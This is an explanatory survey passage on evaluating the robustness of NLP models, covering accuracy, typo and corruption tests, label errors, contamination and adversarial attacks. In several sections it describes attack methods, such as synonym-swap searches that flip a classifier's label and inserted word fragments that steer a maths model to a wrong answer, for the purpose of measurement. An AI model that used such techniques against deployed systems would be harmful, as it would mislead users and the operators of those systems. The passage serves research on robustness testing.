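# Robustness Evaluation of NLP Models: Standard Test Performance, Natural Corruptions and Attacks

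## What robustness means and how its tests are sorted

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language. Its software sorts, translates, summarises or answers questions about text. Almost all of it now runs on machine-learning models, which learn from large numbers of examples instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers usually judge a model by the percentage of correct answers it gives on a test set, a collection of texts with known answers, taken from the same source as the texts the model learned from.

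The text people give a model differs from the test set. They misspell words and drop capitals, and a few, such as spammers, want the model to make mistakes. Robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct answers despite such changes. Tests of robustness fall roughly into three levels, which a single film review can illustrate.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) includes a short film review that praises a "great hook" and "some clever bits" but finds the film "still only partly satisfying". A model that labels reviews positive or negative classified this one as negative with 60.8% confidence. Counting correct labels on unaltered reviews like this measures standard performance, the first level. To test the second level, performance on natural corruptions, a tester adds typos such as "clevr bits" to many reviews, without regard to which model will read them.

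The third level is the attack. TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until a model's answer changes, replaced "bits" with "smithereens", and the same model now called the review positive, with 50.4% confidence. People don't write "clever smithereens" by accident, and the program found it only by searching. The model's confidence in its original answer was not very high, whereas a review it had called positive with 99.9% confidence took seven swaps to flip. One of those swaps replaced "beautifully" with "terribly", which may have changed the review's meaning.

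### Average case and worst case

Let x be a text, y its correct answer and f(x) the model's answer. Standard accuracy is P[f(x) = y], the probability that the model is right on a text picked at random from the source of the test set.

The definitions of the other two levels come from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image classifiers on pictures with added corruptions such as fog, blur and pixelation. They defined corruption robustness as the probability that a classifier f labels a corrupted input correctly, P[f(c(x)) = y], averaged over a set of corruptions c. Ideally, the average weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. They contrasted this average case with adversarial robustness, which is the worst case over small changes tailored to the classifier.

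Defining the worst case for text requires specifying what the attacker may do. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) lets an attacker put at most one typo in each word of a sentence x. The allowed set, B(x), contains every version of the sentence that the attacker can produce this way. Adversarial robustness is the probability that f gives the right answer on every member of B(x), so a single wrong answer counts as a failure on the whole sentence.

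The position of the minimum in the formula can change the score. As Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula, the minimum is outside the probability, so the result is accuracy under the single change that does the most damage across all inputs. Jones and colleagues take the minimum separately for each sentence, so the attacker can use a different typo on each one. Most attacks on text take the second approach, which gives an equal or lower score.

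Allowed sets also get very large. If each word of a ten-word sentence has five permitted forms, the set holds 5¹⁰ sentences, or nearly ten million, which is too many to run a large model on for every test item.

### Ten reviews

An invented example helps distinguish the measures. There are ten film reviews, each with five edited versions. The edited versions serve as the corruptions, and each review's allowed set consists of the original and its five edited versions. A model labels nine of the ten originals correctly and gets the tenth review wrong in every version. Of the other nine reviews, it labels four correctly in every version and gets exactly one edited version wrong for each of the remaining five.

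| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 9 of 10 originals right | 90% |
| Corruption robustness | 40 of 50 edited versions right | 80% |
| Adversarial robustness | 4 of 10 reviews right in every version | 40% |
| Attack success rate, full search | 5 of the 9 originally correct reviews flipped | 56% |
| Accuracy under attack, search finds 3 of the 5 failures | 6 of 10 reviews still standing | 60% |

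The same model on the same fifty edits therefore scores 80% if the tester averages the results and 40% if the tester takes the worst case. Both figures are valid. The average is closer to what users experience if the edits are typical of ordinary mistakes, while the worst case matters when an attacker can try all five edits.

The last row of the table shows a problem that affects nearly every published attack result. A search that misses two of the five failures gives an accuracy of 60% when the true figure is 40%. Jones and colleagues point out that accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on adversarial robustness, and possibly a loose one, because the search may never try the edit that would have worked. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, called certification, that no allowed edit can change the answer. These proofs tend to underestimate robustness, and for the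 large models of 2020 the bounds were too weak to be useful.

Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by mapping each word and its typos to a small set of codes before passing them to the model, which left few enough distinct inputs to check them all. Their system averaged 71.3% across six language tasks, while a rival defence built on a typo corrector scored 35.3% against a simple attack. The 71.3% is exact, but the 35.3% is an upper bound because a stronger attack could lower it, so the real gap was at least 36 points.

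The denominator of attack success rate also varies between papers. In the table, the rate covers only reviews that the model labeled correctly before the attack, which is also how *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) counts it. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) divides by all the altered texts, and *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper behind TextFooler, describes its calculation in much the same way. If an attack returns one altered text for each of the ten reviews, the model mislabels six, including the tenth, which it had wrong before the attack. Dividing by all ten gives a rate of 60%, while counting only the nine it originally had right gives five out of nine, or 56%. The difference is small here but grows with the number of items the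 model had wrong before the attack.

Other papers report the fall in performance. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses the relative decline, which in the example is (90 − 40)/90, or 56% again. This matches the attack success rate because no edit turned a wrong answer into a right one. The same paper also counts how many times an attack queries the model before it succeeds, a rough measure of the attacker's effort. Drops can mislead when read alone. A model that goes from 95% to 80% falls further than one that goes from 82% to 79%, but it still scores higher on the damaged text.

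Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a measure of stability, the share of slightly altered inputs on which a model gives the same answer as on the original, right or wrong. In the ten-review case, stability is 90%, because the five edits of the tenth review all get the same wrong label as the original. A model that labeled every review positive would have a stability of 100%.

### When one score must be lower than another

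In the example, the scores fall from 90% to 80% to 40%. Part of this ordering follows from the definitions. If the allowed set contains the original text and all the corruptions, adversarial robustness cannot exceed either of the other two scores, because a model that is right on every version of a review is also right on the original and on each corruption. A worst-case score below the average is therefore expected, and the useful measurement is the size of the gap.

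A model's corruption robustness is usually lower than its standard accuracy, but it can be higher, because a typo can remove a misleading word and turn an error into a correct answer.

The guarantee no longer holds when the sets differ. Suppose an attacker may only swap a word for a close synonym, while the corruptions are heavy typing errors in every second word. A model could then score 85% against the attacker and 70% on the typos, but this would not show that attacks are milder than typing errors in general. Test sets that people write from scratch to exploit a weakness in some dataset also have no fixed place in the order, because their items are not edits of the original items.

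Even when the sets match, an average is a poor guide to the worst case. If a model fails on ten of fifty edits to ten reviews, its average is 80%, but its adversarial robustness is 80% if all the failures fall on two reviews and zero if each review has one.

Current models show the effect of this clustering. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, all easy for people, and ran 18 models on each question several times. Today's models can answer the same question differently on different runs, which the notation f(x) does not show. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if all four questions were answered correctly on all four runs.

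The second figure is lower by definition, but it is higher than it would be if errors occurred at random. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single tries right. With random errors, it would have got all sixteen tries right in about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, so its failures are concentrated in a few questions. Small differences between models still grow considerably under the stricter count. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

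These percentages describe a deliberately difficult set, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed. More than half of the questions also include an image. The strict score reflects both sensitivity to wording and inconsistency from run to run. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

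### What "targeted" can mean

The word "targeted" is common in this literature and has at least four meanings. In the usual technical sense, a targeted attack is meant to produce one chosen wrong output. For example, someone attacking a program that sorts news into four categories might want a sports story filed specifically under business. An untargeted attack succeeds with any error. When film reviews are classified with only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

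An attack can be targeted in what it searches for but untargeted in how it is scored. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) pick a wrong answer to a maths problem, then search for a few words or word fragments to put in front of the problem that make this answer more probable and the right one less probable. The search stops as soon as the model gives any wrong answer, which counts as a success.

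Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, use "targeted" for an attack on a specific model, as opposed to a static test made of fixed examples. To build their static test, they attacked three models, kept the reviews and articles for which the attack had found edits that fooled all three, and gave those edited texts unchanged to other models. A static test is easy to reuse and gives every model the same texts, but it can easily miss weaknesses specific to the new model.

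More recently, *DecisionRobust* (2026) made its edits against one model, Jev, and then ran them on five others. On sentences from film reviews, at least one edit succeeded for 93.9% of the items that Jev had first got right. For the other five models, the figure was between 64.6% and 77.6%. All of these rates fell, some of them steeply, when only edits that passed a check on meaning were counted.

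An attack can also be called targeted in a looser sense, if it focuses on the words that most affect a model's answer. Several of the programs that Sourati and colleagues used first estimate which words those are, then change only them. This saves effort in the search, whether the attack is meant to cause a specific error or any error.

Then there are tests aimed at a particular dataset or task. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, observe that tests which people design by hand, from intuition or by going through a model's mistakes, are usually specific to one task. Adding a distracting sentence to the end of a passage, for instance, is a way to attack question answering and would be an odd thing to do to a translation system. Attacks that work from a model's internals carry over between tasks much more readily. "Dataset-specific attack" is a less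 confusing name for the hand-designed kind. (Benchmarks add one more use: a "targeted evaluation" may just be a test of a single skill, such as reasoning, with no attacker in sight.)

### Other ways to sort the tests

The split between average and worst case merges two decisions that a tester can make separately. The first is whether to choose the altered texts without regard to the model or by searching for its failures. The second is how to combine the model's answers.

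*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 30 models, tests robustness with mild, everyday changes to the text and scores each item by its worst result. It lowercases the text, contracts phrases ("it is" becomes "it's"), tries to misspell each word with a probability of one in ten, using a Wikipedia list of common misspellings, and turns each space into one to three spaces. An item counts as right only if the model is right on every version, including the original, so a model's robustness score can never exceed its accuracy.

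The texts they chose make this a corruption test, but its scoring looks adversarial. Chen and colleagues use a similar hybrid, in which they put irrelevant sentences containing numbers, drawn from a fixed pool, in front of maths problems. They give credit only when the model solves the problem correctly with every sentence in the pool. They describe this as a measure of average robustness, but their formula measures the worst case over the pool.

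A worst-case score depends on how many versions of each input are tested. In the ten-review example, testing the original and one randomly chosen edit of each review would give an expected score of 80%. Each further edit would lower this by ten points, to 40% with all five. A worst-case score is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of versions is reported.

Even the mild recipe noticeably affected the models of 2022. On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, the accuracy of Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2 dropped from 72.6% to 38.9%. For two datasets, including the IMDB film reviews, Liang and colleagues added rewritten texts whose correct answer had changed, to catch models that ignore the relevant part of the text. They did not apply the recipe to summarisation because it is unclear how typos in the source should change the ideal summary.

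HELM left out some kinds of robustness test, mostly because they were impractical to run at scale or needed data that was hard to get. Searching for worst-case edits takes many queries per item, each depending on the last, which was not feasible for 30 models. Having people try to break models by hand was also too hard to scale up. Testing for distribution shift, where a model is given text from a different source or period than its training text, would have required labels for the source of each text and knowledge of the models' training data, which companies often do not publish.

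Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, a software kit for running such tests, sort them into four kinds and illustrate each with film reviews:

- subpopulations, such as only the reviews under 50 words;
- transformations, such as replacing words with synonyms;
- attacks, such as adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review because it makes the model fail;
- evaluation sets, such as new reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist.

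They say the list is not exhaustive, but it was still useful. When they ran a commercial sentiment model from Salesforce on 172 slices of data, covering three of the four kinds, performance dropped by up to 18% on 12 of the slices. A subpopulation contains no altered text, so in a three-level scheme it belongs under standard performance, as a breakdown of the overall score. Synonym swaps are a transformation when applied blindly, but an attack when a program picks the swap that changes the model's prediction.

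Other papers sort the tests differently. Wang and colleagues sort them by whether the changed data come from artificial edits or naturally occurring shifts, which gives new text sources the same standing as attacks. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, used four groups that match neither Robustness Gym's nor HELM's. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) puts noisy prompts under adversarial robustness and hallucination (the invention of facts) under unfamiliar data.

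Typos can count as attacks or as natural corruptions, depending on how the tests are sorted. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions them among attackers' tools, while Liang and colleagues treat them as the standard example of harmless everyday noise. Both classifications are reasonable, because the same misspelling can come from a hurried typist or from a program that tried many others first.

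## Standard performance on an ordinary test set

A held-out test set contains items that developers kept out of a model's training. The score gives the model's accuracy on those items, but testers usually want to know how it would do on similar ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions under which the score is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on items from the same source in general. The test items must have had no influence on the model, each must be an independent random draw from that single source, and there must be enough of them.

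*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set of test questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The margin of error depends on which one is being estimated, because only generalized accuracy requires allowing for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ reliably on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ in general.

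### The margin of error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of n items a model gets right. This estimates how much the score would vary between random test sets of the same size. For a model that scores 90% on 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 88.1% to 91.9%. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many items.

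Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula usually gives intervals that are much too narrow when a test set has fewer than a few hundred items. For example, a model that gets 30 out of 30 right has p = 1, so its standard error is zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 30 right about 4% of the time.

Related items make scores less precise, even in large test sets. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and when Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With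 ten variants from each of ten templates, this rose to 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct value only 51% of the time, because a model tends to get variants of one template right or wrong together. Robustness tests often produce related items too, and fifty edited texts made from ten film reviews can provide much less information than fifty separate reviews.

### Cues that give the answer away

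Even a precise score doesn't show how a model gets its answers. Much of the evidence on this comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. People hired to write contradictions often just negated the premise. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that models trained on such data learn to associate words like "no" and "never" with contradiction. Researchers call these accidental patterns annotation artefacts.

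Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured how well such cues predict the labels in MNLI, a widely used inference dataset. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses got 54.3% of the labels right, compared with about 33% for guessing. On ANLI, whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, it got 42% to 43%.

They then deleted every noun from the test items and gave the remains to eight large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and to an older model trained specifically for the task. Earlier work had found that people struggle to label many such items. To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated how much of each model's above-chance performance survived:

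R = (accuracy on altered text − chance) / (accuracy on original text − chance)

A model that falls from 90% to 70% on a task with three possible answers keeps (70 − 33.3)/(90 − 33.3), or 65%.

The models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. A high figure here suggests a problem with the dataset, because the deleted words often carried information that a reader needs, whereas in a typo test it would be a good result. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar amounts on the two tasks, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but was tested on only 400 items from each.

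Another possible explanation is that the models remembered MNLI from training. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most of them, two other LLMs wrote the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Volunteers then checked the labels. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on those written to avoid the cues (37% to 57%). Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", reversed the order, with the models keeping 42% to 59% of their performance on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the others.

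Memorisation can't explain this, since none of the models could have seen the new items. However, the set is small, and most items had only one person's label. The models can also do the task properly. With the text intact, they got 93% to 98% of the cue-free items right, so the result doesn't show that they depend on the cues. But a model could get a high MNLI score either by doing the task properly or by using the cues.

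The study also found that raw accuracy can overstate how much performance a model loses on damaged text. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items and kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy. Correcting for its preference for that answer raised the figure to 49%, so part of the apparent loss came from a shift towards one label, and the model could still partly tell the items apart.

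### Wrong labels

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) sampled questions from 15 older benchmarks that many researchers considered solved. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every one that at least one model got wrong. For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from faulty questions or labels. One maths problem, for example, began with ten stalls of cows and later referred to "the twenty stalls". The true number of faults may be higher, because the method misses any question on which all the models agree with a wrong label.

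Some real errors remained after the clean-up. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". When asked what "it" was, they chose the pen instead of the coffee. The faulty labels had made it easy for developers to dismiss the last few percent of errors as noise.

Wrong labels in a test set matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining errors. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied the task of deciding which sense of a word is meant, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. They had lexicographers review suspicious items in an existing test set, then changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The best model scored 95.6% on the corrected set, and the scores of the top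 three model families were too close to rank.

Correcting or removing flawed test items affects model rankings to varying degrees. For systems that turn questions into database queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between rankings on the original and corrected items. In *BenchMarker* (2026), removing badly written questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks moved ten models by at most two places.

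### Test items seen in training

Wrong labels can help detect models that have already seen a test, because the answers a model works out itself should often differ from those labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that one leading reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) matched wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. This suggests that test items got into the training data (contamination), although tuning the model too closely to the benchmark could have the same effect.

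Other checks for contamination are easy to misread. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each test item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. On sentence-pair tasks, it got 43% to 70% of the words exactly right, but mostly by copying them from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23% to 35%. They also searched the public training data of OLMo 2 and found the premises of about 72% of items from ANLI's first two rounds, compared with 21% for MNLI. But these ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, and long hypotheses from either dataset almost never turned up, so the training data contained much of the source text but little of the test itself.

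Contamination may raise scores without changing how models rank. When *BenchMarker* removed the questions its tool had flagged as contaminated, the ranking stayed the same, which is consistent with contamination having raised every model's score by a similar amount. One remedy is to keep the test secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026).

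A public test can also become less reliable without a leak. One criticism of benchmarks described by Hardt (2025) in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* is that researchers who compete on the same test for long enough may build models that exploit its quirks.

### Scores near the ceiling

On the 544 easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models were right on nearly every try but averaged about 86% on the strict family score. If one correct answer in a family's sixteen tries is enough, the eleven best models all score 100%. These models rarely lack the ability altogether, but their reliability varies.

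At this level, single-try accuracy changes little even when reliability changes a lot. When Kelly and colleagues switched GPT-6.2 Astra from its highest reasoning setting to a low one, its single-try accuracy fell by 2.9 points, while its strict family score fell by 18.1 points, to 74.3%.

The models often failed on only one of the four questions in a family. For each of the twelve best models, this was true of between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure, and the model solved the other three questions on every run. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. An ordinary test with one question per skill could easily have used one of the other three and shown almost no failures.

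To check that the questions were easy, Kelly and colleagues gave the first question of each family to four people, who worked without calculators or other tools, and kept only families where at least three answered correctly. On the remaining questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The researchers attributed the wrong answers to human slips. They didn't test people on the variants or on repeated tries, so there is no human figure to compare with the strict score.

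Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The nine best models had strict scores of 83% to 97% on families with text alone and 64% to 89% on families with images. Extra reasoning also helped more with text and symbols than with images. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail or a false premise.

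### Text from a new source

Tests of natural distribution shift use unaltered text from a new source, such as restaurant reviews for a model trained on film reviews. They are intermediate between tests of standard performance, which use text from the same source as the training data, and tests of corruption robustness, which alter the text.

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, created shifts between training and test data from seven datasets, either by splitting a dataset or by pairing it with a similar one. They trained models on short reviews by film critics and tested them on long reviews by the public, and vice versa. They also split restaurant reviews by cuisine and news stories by publisher. Their thirteen models ranged from simple word counts to pretrained transformers, which learn from large amounts of general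 text before training on a specific task. Transformers are the type of network behind today's LLMs.

Transformers were much more robust to changes in the test data. When the test moved from image captions to video captions, an older kind of network's score dropped by more than 35%, while the transformer RoBERTa's score rose slightly. BERT, another transformer, was trained on inference items from telephone conversations and scored 81.4% on items from that source and 82.3% on items from letters. Larger versions of the same model did not have smaller drops, but RoBERTa, which was trained on more text than BERT, was more robust.

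Two years later, a much larger study had a less encouraging result. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 models, most of them adapted to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Most models did much worse on 15 other question-answering datasets, which included questions on news stories, product reviews and medical articles, than on SQuAD. The two findings are compatible, since a change from telephone calls to letters is fairly mild, while a change of dataset can alter how people wrote the questions as well as the topic.

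Models that do well on SQuAD also tend to do well elsewhere, so a raw score on new data mixes general skill with robustness. Awadalla and colleagues separated the two by fitting a trend to the models given full training on SQuAD. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that trend. For example, if models that score 85 on SQuAD typically average 60 on the other datasets, a model that scores 85 on SQuAD and averages 66 on the others would have an effective robustness of six points.

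Two training methods designed to improve robustness left models on the trend. Models given only instructions, or a few examples in the prompt, were clearly above it. The best fully trained model beat the best prompted one by more than ten points on SQuAD but did about equally well on the other datasets. Training GPT-type models on 1,024 SQuAD examples instead of 16 lowered their effective robustness, which suggests that they were specialising in SQuAD.

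Later results also favour general-purpose models. Philippov and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Meconi and colleagues in which GPT-4o scored 83.2 on a standard word-sense test and a specialised system scored 83.0. On text from other domains, GPT-4o and another general model, DeepSeek-V3, performed far better than the specialised system.

Outsiders can't see what current LLMs were trained on, so it is often unclear which sources are new to them. Newly written text avoids this problem, but a difference in scores between an old and a new test set can come from the text, the difficulty or the quality of the labels. GPT-4o got 81.5% on MNLI and 98.2% on the new MNLI-style items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected. This doesn't show that it handles new text better than old, because the researchers kept only items on which the volunteers' labels matched the intended answer, which probably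 removed many of the ambiguous ones.

Correcting labels can change the sign of a robustness result. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that the effective robustness of 22 models on a set of difficult pictures rose from −3.7 points with the original labels to +2.1 points with corrected ones.

### The baseline for every drop

Testers measure the damage done by typos or attacks as a drop from standard accuracy, so uncertainty in standard accuracy makes the drop uncertain too. They can reduce the uncertainty in the drop by comparing results item by item. Miller recommends this for two models that answer the same questions, and the same calculation works for one model on original and altered texts.

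Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right. Typos turn 45 of its correct answers into errors and 20 of its errors into correct answers, so it now gets 875 right, a drop of 2.5 points. If the tester treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of items, the 95% interval for the drop is plus or minus 2.8 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Comparing the results item by item narrows the interval to plus or minus 1.6 points, which is enough to show a real drop.

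A baseline score can be wrong in ways that more test items won't fix. For example, if a model has memorised some answers and typos stop it from recognising the questions, part of the drop in its score comes from failed recall, and the model might lose less on questions it has never seen.

Wrong labels can also make an attack look successful when it has corrected the model. If a model's wrong answer matches a wrong label, the answer counts as correct, and an edit that leads the model to the true answer counts as a successful attack. On one sample of pictures that models often get wrong, the best model in *Hard or Mislabeled?* lost 13% of its recorded correct answers after the labels were fixed, because those answers named things that weren't in the picture.

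## Tests with typos, noise and rewording

In a corruption test, the drop in accuracy depends on the model and on how the tester damaged or reworded the texts. Published tests use such different methods that two results "with typos" may be barely comparable.

### Making the test

The tester first chooses which kinds of change to make to the text. Typing slips replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, so "film" becomes "fikm". Other letter errors swap, drop, double or add letters. Spacing errors split a word, merge two words or add extra spaces. Scanning software confuses characters that look alike, such as "rn" and "m". A paraphrase changes the words or grammar but keeps the meaning. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a free IBM tool that offers 68 kinds of change, some of them invisible to a reader, such as replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one.

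The rate is the share of the text that changes, and it means little without its unit. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered Wikipedia text at rates of 5%, 30% and 50% and measured how much this changed what the small 2019 model GPT-2 wrote next. At 5%, keyboard slips changed its output about four times as much as synonyms did. But the rate was a share of characters for slips and a share of words for synonyms. If words have five letters, changing 5% of the characters alters about 23% of the words, so the difference in units could explain much of the gap.

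In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) instead set the error rate by words, making versions of each question with errors in 10%, 30% and 50% of its words. One damaged question about logical fallacies contains "slmeone", "baf" and "becquse", which most people can still read. It also replaces "when" with "which", a different word rather than a misspelling.

Testers usually place the errors at random but leave part of the text unchanged. In their tests, Kodavali and Singh changed only the question, not the answer options. Putting the typos in the words a model relies on most would make the test more like an attack.

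Random placement requires a seed, a number that fixes all of a program's random choices, so that anyone who uses the same seed gets the same typos. Each seed gives only one of many possible sets of errors. In "The film is not worth seeing", a wrong letter in "film" does little harm, but one that turns "not" into "now" reverses the meaning. Running the test with several seeds shows how much the result depends on where the errors fall. If a test combines several changes, their order also matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", but merging them first gives "Helloworld".

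The drop in accuracy, the usual score for these tests, can hide most of the changes in a model's answers. When Tran replaced words with ones that people often confuse with them, such as "their" with "there", accuracy hardly moved on any of the models tested. About fifty answers changed on each model, but the new errors and the new correct answers cancelled out.

### One wrong letter, several tokens

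Before an LLM processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers usually build this list by repeatedly joining sequences of letters that often occur together, a method called byte-pair encoding. A common word such as "clever" may therefore have its own token. The misspelling "clevr" is probably not on the list, so the tokeniser splits it into smaller pieces, perhaps "cle" and "vr". The missing letter thus replaces a familiar token with two that rarely appeared together in the model's training data, and neither means anything like "clever".

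Typos also cause problems for models that read text letter by letter. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) explain in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that many such models learn to detect particular short sequences of letters. A missing or extra letter breaks up those sequences, so the model's internal representation of the word can change completely.

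Changes that look trivial to a reader can also alter the tokens. Tran lists science questions that models answered correctly until the program doubled some of the spaces between words. Swapping one word for a commonly confused one also turned a right answer into a wrong one without changing the number of tokens, so a longer string of tokens is not the only cause of errors.

Typos change how text is split into tokens, which makes it harder to study their effects inside a model. Chan and colleagues compared GPT-2's internal activity on clean and damaged text and found the lowest similarity for keyboard slips and random letter changes. However, these errors change the number of tokens, so the tenth token of the damaged text may belong to a different word from the tenth of the original. Some of the measured difference comes from this misalignment.

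### Simulated and collected errors

A program can produce any number of random typos, but people's mistakes follow patterns, such as confusing words that sound alike, forgetting accents and using the wrong verb ending. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested the translation systems of the time on both kinds of error.

They collected real errors from corrections to French and German Wikipedia articles and from texts by learners of German and Czech. They built a table of words and their misspellings from these errors, then replaced every word in the test set that had an entry. This affected 40% to 51% of the words, depending on the language. For the simulated errors, they swapped two letters inside each word of four or more letters, put one keyboard typo in every word, or scrambled all the letters of every word.

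The German-to-English results are BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human translation. Nematus processes text as pieces of words, while the other two systems process it as letters.

| System | Clean text | Swapped letters | Keyboard slips | Scrambled words | Collected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
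| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |

Every kind of error made the translations much worse. The collected errors did less damage than the keyboard slips, but they affected only about 40% of the German words, while the slips affected every word. The table therefore can't show which kind is worse at the same rate.

Belinkov and Bisk's training experiments are better evidence that simulated keyboard slips and collected errors differ. When they trained a simple French-to-English model on text with simulated slips, its score on new slips rose from 4.3 to 29.8, but its score on collected errors rose only from 12.6 to 13.2. Training on collected errors instead produced scores of 27.5 on collected errors and 5.3 on simulated slips. A developer who tested the first model only on simulated slips would have thought it could handle typos.

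Spell-checking recovered only part of the loss. Google Translate scored 38.7 on clean German text and 18.6 on text with collected errors. Accepting the first suggestion from Google's spell-checker raised the score to 25.0. In Czech, where the checker often had many possible word endings to choose from, its corrections made translations slightly worse.

Karpukhin and colleagues later showed that training on simulated errors can prepare a model for real ones if it includes the right mix of error types. They trained on text with letters randomly deleted, added, replaced and swapped, then tested on real errors. With about 39% of the German words misspelled, their model scored 23.3, compared with 12.5 for a model trained on clean text. Deletions, which Belinkov and Bisk had not simulated, mattered most. Leaving them out of training reduced the score to 15.0.

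They also varied the rate of misspellings. With 2.4% of the German words misspelled, the score of the model trained on clean text fell from 34.2 to 32.7, and with 9.7% misspelled it fell to 27.9. Across the three source languages and all the rates they tried, each 1% of misspelled words lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The damage was therefore roughly proportional to the rate, and a test with errors in 40% of words greatly overstates the damage from a careful typist's errors.

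Text with real errors inserted by a program still differs from text that people wrote. Training with simulated errors made almost no difference on Reddit posts. According to Karpukhin and colleagues, this is because such posts contain few misspellings and differ from edited text mainly in their slang, new words, emoticons and deliberate abbreviations, such as the French "catho" for "catholique".

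These translation systems all predate today's LLMs, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model handles typos. The problem with simulated errors remains, because most of the newer tests use them.

### Typing errors in Japanese

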